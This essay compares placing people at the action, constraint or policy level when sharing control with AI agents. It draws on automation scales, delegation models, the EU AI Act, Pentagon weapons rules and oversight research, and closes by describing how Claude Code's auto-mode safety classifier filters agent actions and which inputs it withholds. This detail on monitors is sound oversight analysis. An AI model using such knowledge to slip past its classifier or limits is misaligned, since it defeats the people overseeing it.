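# Where people should sit when they share control with AI: approving actions, setting limits or choosing goals

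## Three places for a person in a chain of control

An AI agent is a software system that combines one or more AI models with tools and acts on someone's behalf, for example by searching websites, editing files, running commands or sending messages. A person can share control with an agent at three levels. At the action level, the person carries out or approves each step. At the constraint level, the person sets limits in advance and the agent acts freely within them. At the policy level, the person chooses the goal, the plan or the priorities, and the agent works out the steps.

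A person sees different things from each of these positions. Someone who approves plans rather than individual commands may never see a command. Engineers faced the same choice decades ago with undersea robots, aircraft and factories, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Supervisory control

In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes automation as everything that machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it themselves. He studied one form in particular, supervisory control, in which a machine runs the moment-to-moment process while a person plans the work, gives instructions, monitors the machine and steps in when something goes wrong.

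A robot arm that MIT researchers programmed in the late 1970s shows the division of labour. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a short routine: grip the nut, rotate the gripper half a turn, pull, and measure the resistance. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, returned and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could then run the whole job with one button instead of steering every turn, and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

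Machines of this kind form a hierarchy in which goals pass down and results pass up. In a factory, a scheduler sets the week's output, supervisory computers turn the schedule into settings for each production line, and small controllers open and close valves to hold those settings. Sensor readings go back up, and each layer summarizes them for the layer above. Higher layers plan over longer periods and mostly don't interfere with the lower layers' decisions. An AI agent has a similar structure. It turns a request into a plan, the plan into steps, and the steps into commands, and it may change the plan based on the result of each command.

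The action level and the policy level are positions in this hierarchy, but the constraint level has no position of its own. A ban on touching the payroll files, for example, applies to every plan and command under it, including ones nobody had thought of when they wrote the ban.

### What the scales of automation measure

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It has ten levels:

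1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
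7. The computer does the whole job and then reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. The computer judges whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

People argue most about the step from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, the machine acts only after a person approves, which researchers call management by consent. At level 6, it acts unless a person stops it, which is called management by exception. The latter term also covers machines that refer only unusual cases to a person.

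A single number is a crude description of a system that does several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A bank's fraud software might collect every transaction and rank the suspicious ones without human help, but let an employee choose which accounts to freeze. The paper recommends that designers judge each such arrangement first by its effect on the people who work with it, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

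Both schemes measure how much of a task the machine does, but not which decisions the person keeps. Suppose one agent stops for approval before it deletes a single file, and another stops for approval of a plan to reorganise a company's whole archive. Both are at level 5. The four stages do not distinguish them either, because choosing a plan and choosing the next command both involve gathering information, analysing it, making a choice and carrying it out.

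Critics have even questioned whether levels are worth having. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues reported in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013) that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, told the department to abandon the debate over how to define them. The board observed that a military mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that people and computers may divide each one differently. Bradshaw and colleagues added that the levels cannot always be ranked, because a machine can have a lot of freedom from outside control but little ability to look after itself, or the reverse. NASA's early Mars rovers were able to look after themselves but had little freedom, because the agency did not fully trust their advanced capabilities and had a large team of engineers micromanage them.

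This criticism applies most strongly to using the levels as a roadmap, with every machine expected to progress towards level ten. It applies less to using them to describe one function at one moment, and the four-stage model had already allowed a system to be at several levels at once. The same caution applies to the three placements, because one person can set limits, approve a plan and still insist on approving the riskiest commands.

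Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace many of the problems with levels of autonomy to their neglect of orientation, the work of making sense of a situation. These models assume a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with the person either inside or outside it. Most of the difficulty lies in orientation, but the levels concentrate on decisions and actions. A person can have the formal right to decide without knowing what the decision is about.

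### Five ways to delegate

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* comes closer to the question of which decisions a person keeps. It discusses military drones, where one operator might have to direct a group of vehicles while also doing another job. The paper's model is the way people have always directed other people. A supervisor keeps overall responsibility, gives instructions as loose or as detailed as the case needs, and leaves the subordinate limited authority. The subordinate has to know the work, the supervisor has to know what the subordinate can't do, and the two need a shared language for tasks, goals and limits.

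Miller distinguished five kinds of instruction, and each creates a different duty. The last column of the table sorts them into the placements.

| What the supervisor gives | What the subordinate must do | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: a state of the world to bring about | Reach it by any available means, or report that it is impossible | Policy level |
| A plan: a series of actions | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it is impossible | Policy level |
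| Things to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if not | Constraint level |
| Things to achieve: actions or states that any solution must include | Achieve them if possible, and report if not | Constraint level |
| Priorities: how good or bad various outcomes would be | Seek the most valuable result by that measure | Policy level |

The difference between giving a subordinate a goal and giving it a plan is easy to underrate. "Free up two hundred gigabytes" and "delete these three folders" may have the same result when things go well. But a supervisor who sets a goal has accepted any means of reaching it, including means nobody has described yet, while one who sets a plan has accepted its outcome, because the subordinate must follow the plan even if it achieves nothing useful.

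Things to achieve are the hardest to place. Miller calls them "positive constraints", which supports putting them at the constraint level. For example, a requirement that every flight pass through a given meeting point narrows the range of acceptable plans without choosing one. But Miller also describes them as sub-goals, and a long enough list of sub-goals amounts to a plan.

Priorities need an example. Miller's group built a system in which commanders stated in advance how much different requests for battlefield communications were worth. Any request for weather information might get an importance of 0.2, while a request for weather information from a particular satellite, on behalf of a reconnaissance task, got 0.8. The system compared each incoming request with the commander's statements, usually from the most specific to the most general, and took the value of the first match. An automatic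 controller then shared out the bandwidth. The commander had shaped every allocation and approved none of them. Miller calls such a set of value statements a "policy", which is narrower than the policy level, where goals and plans belong too. (The paper's other system, a "playbook" interface, lets an operator call up ready-made plans as a sports coach does.)

Approving a plan that the machine has drafted also counts as a policy-level decision, although it looks like approving an action. The level depends on what the person decides, whoever wrote the plan. By accepting the plan, the person settles how the job will be done and leaves the machine to work out the steps. The boundary is less clear when the plan is a list of forty exact commands, because the machine has nothing left to work out and the person has in effect approved forty actions at once.

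### The user's role as a scale

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base a newer scale on what the user does. They define an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without the user, and they treat this as a decision for developers, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action.

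*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for a user who asks an agent for a research report about generative AI in the United States. The agent's model and tools are the same in each case. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for summaries or code. A *collaborator* edits a shared plan, divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, or reaches an action that needs a signature. An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

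*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale's five roles and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank. It calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

Like its predecessors, though, it measures the machine's freedom, and the user's decisions do not move steadily up or down the hierarchy as that freedom grows. The consultant reviews the agent's plan and can have it redone, which is a policy-level decision. The approver, one step up in agent autonomy, sees the plan for information only and signs off on individual actions. So as the agent gains autonomy, the user moves down the hierarchy from the plan to the single action. The approver may also specify beforehand which actions will need approval, which is a constraint-level decision.

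### One task at three levels

Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to remove old records from its customer database. The agent takes "old" to mean that the customer has ordered nothing for seven years, and it finds 42,000 matching records. But about 3,000 of them belong to active customers who came from a firm the retailer bought. Their order dates went missing in the transfer, and the database filled each gap with 1 January 1970. A few dozen other records are evidence in a lawsuit, which the retailer has to keep.

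At the action level, an employee approves or rejects each command before the agent runs it. The agent asks to list the tables, then to count the matching records, then to delete them in forty-two batches of a thousand, with a separate request for each batch. This is the only placement in which someone sees the exact instruction that will do the damage, and an employee who knows the business might find 42,000 suspiciously high. But the command correctly follows the request, which implied deleting customers whose last order is more than seven years old. The employee would have to ask for a sample of the data to see the false dates, and the screen shows nothing about a lawsuit. By the thirtieth identical batch, the employee may also be checking less carefully because the machine has usually been right, a risk called automation complacency.

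At the constraint level, the employee sets limits before the agent starts. The agent may touch only the customer table and delete at most 5,000 records a day. It must first copy each record to an archive that lasts ninety days, and it may not delete any record marked for legal hold. From then on, the employee sees only the cases in which a limit stops the agent. These limits cap the harm at any hour, but the employee can miss any mistake that doesn't break one. The agent could delete all 3,000 active customers in one day without exceeding its limit, and the legal-hold mark protects the lawsuit records only if somebody in the legal department has applied it.

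How the limit works also matters. Miller's subordinate has to avoid forbidden actions "if possible", so the limit is an instruction. A database permission is stronger because the agent cannot delete from a table that its account has no right to change.

At the policy level, the employee reads a plain-language page that explains the purpose of the clean-up, what "old" means, the order of the steps and what happens to invoices that refer to a deleted customer. The lawsuit has a good chance of coming up here, because the employee is considering which records the company needs. The employee might decide that the purpose is privacy rather than storage space, that anything of interest to the lawyers stays, and that the agent should keep any record whose status is in doubt. The false dates can still get through, because the employee agrees to "no order for seven years" and the fault appears only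 when the agent turns that phrase into a query. The rule about doubtful cases would save the 3,000 customers if the agent recognised 1970 as a doubtful date. An employee who has not worked with the database for a year may not think to ask about the dates, and may have trouble taking over if the run goes wrong, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

The consequences of any of these oversights depend on whether the action can be undone, which none of the three placements determines. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates this question from who must approve an action. Approval is part of the interaction design, while reversibility is a property of the action and depends on how the tool works and how practical it is to roll the change back. A permanent deletion stays permanent however many people approve it, so making it reversible requires replacing it with a different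 action, such as the ninety-day archive.

### Meaningful oversight

In every version of the example, a person was involved and the deletion of 3,000 customers could still go ahead. Meaningful oversight therefore requires more than a person's presence. The person needs the information that would reveal a wrong outcome, the competence to recognise it, the time to respond and the authority to change it. The employee who approves batches has authority and perhaps time, but lacks information. A lawyer with the whole table open would have the information but might not know what a date in 1970 means.

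Someone can have all four and still approve everything, so the person must also actually change wrong outcomes often enough to matter. Manheim and Homewood make a similar demand of companies. They argue that saying there is a human in the loop does not show that a system is meaningfully supervised. The company has to explain which risks the person addresses and how the arrangement copes with the known ways in which such people fail. In some systems, they write, the person is there to tick a box, and the design makes no use of the person's judgment.

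When no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. In the database example, coverage is the share of wrong deletions that come before a person, detection is the share of those that the person recognises as wrong, and remediation is the share of recognised errors that the person can prevent or repair. With invented figures of 60%, 50% and 90%, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the employee saves 810 of the 3,000 customers. If the company has the employee check every batch and the extra load cuts detection to 20%, the product falls to 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the employee saves only 540. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of oversight, although experiments would be needed to show whether attention really declines that steeply.

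The product also has weaknesses. It counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who catches a hundred trivial mistakes but misses the lawsuit records scores well. Someone also has to know how many errors there were, which usually means planting some or paying for an independent audit.

Remediation joins two activities that Manheim and Homewood want to keep apart. Control, in their usage, prevents failures. It acts before or during operation, through limits that engineers build in or through a person who decides in real time. Oversight is a matter of policy and governance, or else it comes after the event, and it often works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid the next one. Any oversight that does prevent a failure needs control to do it: an alarm stops nothing unless someone can act on it. ("Meaningful oversight" is the broader term and covers a person who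 blocks a bad deletion as well as one who reverses it.)

The distinction depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a factory inspector rejects faulty parts at the end of an automated line, a manager can describe the inspector as a control within the production system or as oversight of the machines. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as the company states how the supervision works and what it is for.

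Limits can replace a person entirely only if their designers have formalised every situation that matters, which is possible for a fuel injector but not yet for a general-purpose agent. Review after the event lets a person read the logs later, but it can undo only harm that is still reversible. A bank that discovers a fraud in time can reverse the payment. If the retailer's agent deleted 3,000 customer records with no archive, an auditor who discovers the loss a month later can explain it and prevent a repeat, but cannot recover the records.

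## The case for a person who approves or carries out each action

A bad plan harms nobody until someone or something acts on it. The retailer's agent misread the request and counted the wrong records, but its 3,000 customers were not harmed until the delete command ran. Supporters of the action level argue that the action is the last point at which anyone can prevent harm. Errors made higher up, such as a badly chosen goal or a limit nobody thought to set, also do damage only through actions. The argument is strong for a permanent deletion, a surgical cut or a missile launch, but weak for actions that are easy to reverse, because a later check can prevent the harm just as well.

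People also make plans and set limits away from the place where the AI will act. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives the example of a drone that photographs a village from low altitude. Its operator has planned a route around the sacred buildings, but the instructions don't cover a funeral procession. If the drone meets one while flying itself, it may carry on over the mourners. An operator who watches live can turn it away. To do that, the operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The paper includes ethical and legal facts in this, as well as physical ones.

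The remaining argument is about who answers for the result. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes it by describing a decision that went wrong. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility belonged to the platoon leader. Ramos writes that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that it should only inform such a decision, not make it. Weapons that choose their own targets may work over open ocean, but on a city street a child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured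 or planting a bomb.

The story is poor evidence that people on the spot decide correctly, because every report pointed the same way and a well-trained leader approved the wrong action. It is better evidence for accountability, since it was clear afterwards who had decided. Ramos also argues that "AI computes; it does not judge", which is partly a prediction about technology and could turn out to be false. The accountability argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a machine with better judgement than any platoon leader would still not be someone a court could punish or a wounded soldier could confront.

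### How management by consent works

Management by consent has four steps. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and an accounts clerk has to approve each payment.

1. **Proposal.** The agent specifies the exact action: 48,000 euros, to this account, for this invoice, today. The payment software then holds the transfer until it receives the clerk's approval. If the agent merely has an instruction to ask first, the whole arrangement depends on the agent following it.
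2. **Display.** The clerk sees the payment and, ideally, whatever would reveal that it is wrong, such as the fact that the supplier's bank details changed two days ago after an email. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "routine payment to a regular supplier", the clerk can judge only the summary.
3. **Decision.** The clerk approves, rejects, amends or asks for more information. Silence has to count as refusal. If the money goes out because nobody replied within an hour, the company is using management by exception. The approval also covers only the payment on the screen, so the agent has to ask again if the account number changes.
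4. **Record.** The system stores the proposal, the display, the clerk's name and decision, and what the agent then did. A name and a time prove only that somebody clicked. An auditor who wants to know whether the clerk should have noticed the fraud has to see what the clerk saw.

A clerk who carries out a payment instead of approving it goes through the same steps but has to handle the details. The clerk must look at an account number to type it, but could easily approve one unread. Carrying out the payment takes longer, and the clerk can still accurately copy a false number.

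A machine that can act alone can still be required to get a person's approval. The American arms company Anduril makes the Altius drones, which can find and track targets and run a whole mission on their own. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which relies on a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still approve each attack. The drones' owner could choose to supervise them much more loosely.

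### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers and military authorities have adopted parts of this view, but neither of the two most cited texts requires a person to approve every action.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applicants, grades exams or assesses creditworthiness, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, Article 14 requires that these overseers be able to:

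- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

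Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, not what they must do in each case. If a bank's software rejected loan applications automatically and an employee could reverse any rejection, the bank might satisfy the article although nobody had approved a single decision. (Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions separately.) A stop button is also a tool for management by exception. The requirement on automation bias is modest too. The developer has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

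The rule for remote biometric identification comes much closer to approval of each action. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a camera feed with a watch list. The organisation using one may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people, so there is a record of who can answer for the check. But they confirm only the identification, not any arrest or search that may follow. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

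None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, including hiring software and remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

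### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The central rule of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that designers must build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Hammerton (2025), in *LAWS Need Laws*, observes that this rule, read closely, does not require a human in the loop, though a quick reader would think it does. As Lawfare explains, the directive determines which systems need an extra formal review before anyone may develop them. It does not ban any type of weapon.

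The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This second category resembles management by consent, but its limits are unclear. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the operator's approval still covers a lone tank that may have belonged to the formation. The clerk's approval had the same limitation, since it covered a payment only as the screen showed it.

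There is also no agreed definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for leaving key terms ambiguous. A commentary in War on the Rocks defends the American approach. It argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the judgement that counts is the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. The comparison with conventional weapons is only partly convincing, because a crew has normally aimed an artillery shell at something before firing it, whereas some weapons select their target after launch.

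Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the department should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and define human judgement across the whole engagement. That definition would allow for people at all three levels.

The directive's wording dates from 25 January 2023 and may not last. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September, and ordered yearly reviews after that. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a commander can have without approving individual strikes. Nguyen and Horowitz,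 in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command.

Some people want Congress to go further. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal uses of AI. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Such rules would still have to deal with a warning from a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

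### Rules that assign an impossible job

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues against rules of this kind. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, citing experiments in which people failed to tell good advice from bad. He also argues that the policies do harm because relying on a person to catch errors makes it look acceptable for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm rather than fix or reject it.

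In a small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, and told them that university rules required a human overseer. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The researchers chose the time limit and studied the participants' experiences, so the study can't show how many errors such checking misses. It does show how easily a rule can require a human overseer without ensuring that the person has the conditions needed to do the job.

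Supporters of action-level approval can accept a good deal of this. Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an official can't check these when making the decision. The accounts clerk, by contrast, can check with the supplier by telephone. Green's remedy might also allow an approval step. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

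The point about legitimacy is harder to answer because it holds even when the overseer is fairly good. Even if the clerk catches half of the fraudulent payments, the company may buy an agent that it would have rejected without the clerk, and lose more money than before. A company should therefore not count the approval step as a reason to deploy the agent until someone has measured what the step achieves.

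### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control room light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the blame fell on them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in charge, stalled the aircraft.

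Elish argues that these operators received more of the blame than their share of the control justified, without claiming that they made no mistakes. Diplomats have since taken up this worry in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that delegates there discuss "nominal human control", in which a person has little or no influence and is present mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame.

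Management by consent is particularly vulnerable to this because every approval records a name and a time. That record was supposed to make accountability possible, but it also makes it easy to end an inquiry with the person who gave the approval. Unlike Elish's operators, an approver can veto an action before it happens, but this helps only if the approver can tell when to use the veto. The employee who approved forty-two batches of deletions could have vetoed each one but had no way to see the false dates on the screen.

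Ramos was in a better position to accept responsibility than that employee, who is held responsible because their name is on a log. A platoon leader knows the soldiers who send in reports, is trained to question them, and can order them to hold fire.

### Control without a person at every action

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approach the problem from the philosophy of free will. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines and set two conditions:

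- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the system's conduct back to at least one person in its design or use who understands what the system can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve or carry out each action. A lift meets both, although nobody approves each closing of its doors. The doors reopen when someone stands between them, as the designers and passengers would want, and an engineer who understands the mechanism has certified it. The retailer's clean-up fails both conditions even with an employee approving every batch. The agent follows the phrase "no order for seven years" without regard to its purpose, which did not include deleting active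 customers. The employee doesn't understand how the agent handles a missing date, and perhaps nobody else in the company does either.

This account weakens the claim that control requires approval of each action, but it also explains when approval is useful. Tracking is demanding because a system has to respond to the reasons that matter even in situations its designers never listed, such as the funeral procession. Until a machine can do that reliably, a person on the spot may be the only part of the system that can. Approval is then a way to achieve tracking, and the case for it weakens as machines improve or their surroundings become more predictable.

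Having a person approve each action does not make tracing easier in the same way. If no one understands a complex AI model well enough to predict what it will do, approving its actions won't give a person that understanding. Someone could still be held responsible for deciding to use a system that nobody understood, which may be the more serious charge.

### Who can fairly answer for the result

Answering for an action can mean explaining it or deserving blame for it. Approvers can nearly always give some explanation, because they can report what they saw and why they agreed, but blame requires more. Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions from Sterz and colleagues for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted person may lack), and the intention to do the job properly. These conditions were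 not written as a test of blame, but they work well as one. An approver who lacked the first three through no fault of their own is a poor candidate for blame, even if the log shows that they approved the action.

Imagine that the fraudulent payment of 48,000 euros goes out in two companies. In the first, the screen showed the recent change of bank details in red, and the clerk wasn't busy but approved the payment without calling the supplier. That clerk can fairly be blamed. In the second, the screen showed "routine payment", and a manager expected three hundred approvals by five o'clock. There, the manager and whoever designed the display are mostly responsible. Knowing which clerk approved a payment helps investigators find out what happened, but it isn't enough to decide who is to blame.

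Having several approvers complicates this further. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the crew of a Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. The pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and intelligence analyst may each have part of the information, and they know enough to control the aircraft well only when they combine it. A military hierarchy can still establish who gave the order, but when four departments of a company must approve each payment, each may rely on the other three to check it.

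The accountability argument therefore supports approving each action only where the approver has real control and does more than sign. It also applies beyond the action level, because a commander who authorises a mission in advance, or a manager who signs off an agent's limits, can be just as identifiable. But such people can answer for different things. A commander who sends drones against a tank formation is responsible for accepting the risk that the formation will scatter. If a drone then destroys a vehicle that was never part of the formation, no one has looked at that vehicle and decided that it was a target.

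## The case for a person who sets limits and lets the machine act inside them

A limit covers actions that nobody will review individually. When an accounts clerk approves three hundred payments a day, the company depends on three hundred separate judgements, some made at the end of the working day. A finance director can instead set one rule that the agent may pay only registered suppliers, into accounts that have not changed for thirty days. The director can spend a week on the rule, consult the auditors and test it on last year's payments. The payment software then applies it consistently to every transfer, without noticeable delay. Speed matters most where machines act faster than people can react, as in automated trading or the Aegis air-defence system on warships. An auditor can later read the rule and check that the software enforced it.

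Engineers have another reason to like limits. In run time assurance, a separate component sits between a controller and the machine it controls, passing on safe commands and changing unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this component is no harder to verify when the controller is more complex, and that nobody has to verify it again when the controller changes. This is a big advantage with AI models, which few people understand well enough to predict and which companies replace often. A new model may behave differently, but the ban on recently changed bank accounts works as before. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself, and they warn that a guarantee fails if the real system differs too much from the mathematical model on which the guarantee is based.

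### Management by exception

Silence counts as refusal under management by consent but as approval under management by exception, which has two forms that make very different demands on the person.

In the veto form, the agent announces each payment and sends it an hour later unless the clerk objects. The clerk still has three hundred payments to watch, and any the clerk misses go out. In the referral form, the agent makes every payment within the limits and holds the rest for the clerk, who might see a dozen a day. Those dozen need the clerk's approval, so the referral form keeps management by consent for a small share of the work.

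The main argument for having a person set limits is that the machine refers only payments outside those limits, so the clerk can concentrate on the ones that need attention. But the clerk won't see a bad payment that falls within the limits. The machine would refer the fraudulent payment of 48,000 euros because the supplier's bank details had changed two days earlier, but it would let through a padded invoice from a genuine supplier with an old account.

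Limits also differ in what they restrict. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate browsers, files and terminals, include narrower permissions, escalation to a person and rollback among the available controls. For the payment agent, the main kinds might look like this:

| Kind of limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Never pay an account outside the supplier register | Someone adds a false supplier to the register |
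| Cap on spending or access | Pay at most 10,000 euros at a time and 200,000 a day | The agent makes twenty false payments of 9,900 euros |
| Isolated environment, or sandbox | Work on a copy of the accounts with no connection to the bank | An employee transfers the results to the real accounts unchecked |
| Reversible step first | Schedule each payment for the next day so that staff can cancel it | Nobody reads the schedule |
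| Referral of unusual cases | Hold any payment to a recently changed account | The fraud looks like an ordinary payment |

A cap also has to count the right thing. Chen and colleagues note that a single shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can do the work of many mouse clicks and carry more authority over files and networks. Limiting an agent to fifty actions an hour achieves little if one of them can delete a database.

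### The automatic mode of Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer, and it used to ask for approval before most of these actions. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an automatic mode, called auto mode, and on 14 August it began making it the default for new sessions on several plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each action now goes through a fixed sequence:

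1. The software applies any permission rules that match the action. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt for the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it through.
2. The software lets through actions that only read, as well as edits inside the project folder, with exceptions for certain protected files. Developers can usually undo such edits because their tools keep earlier versions.
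3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier. This is a second AI model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer route.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver. It first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, then runs a slower check, with written reasoning, on whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its commands so that neither a persuasive excuse from the agent nor a hostile instruction on a web page can sway it directly. But withholding results can also hide useful evidence. In the retailer's clean-up, the false dates of 1970 would have appeared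 only in the results of a query, so the classifier would not have received them.

By default, the classifier blocks several dozen kinds of action, including mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live production systems and permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. A user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user tells it to "force-push this branch", but not if the user only tells it to "clean up the repo".

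A stricter category, the hard denials, blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can't lift this block by asking, so a person who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the rule is still a setting, and Anthropic warns in the configuration guide that a user who writes a new list of hard denials without the defaults removes it.

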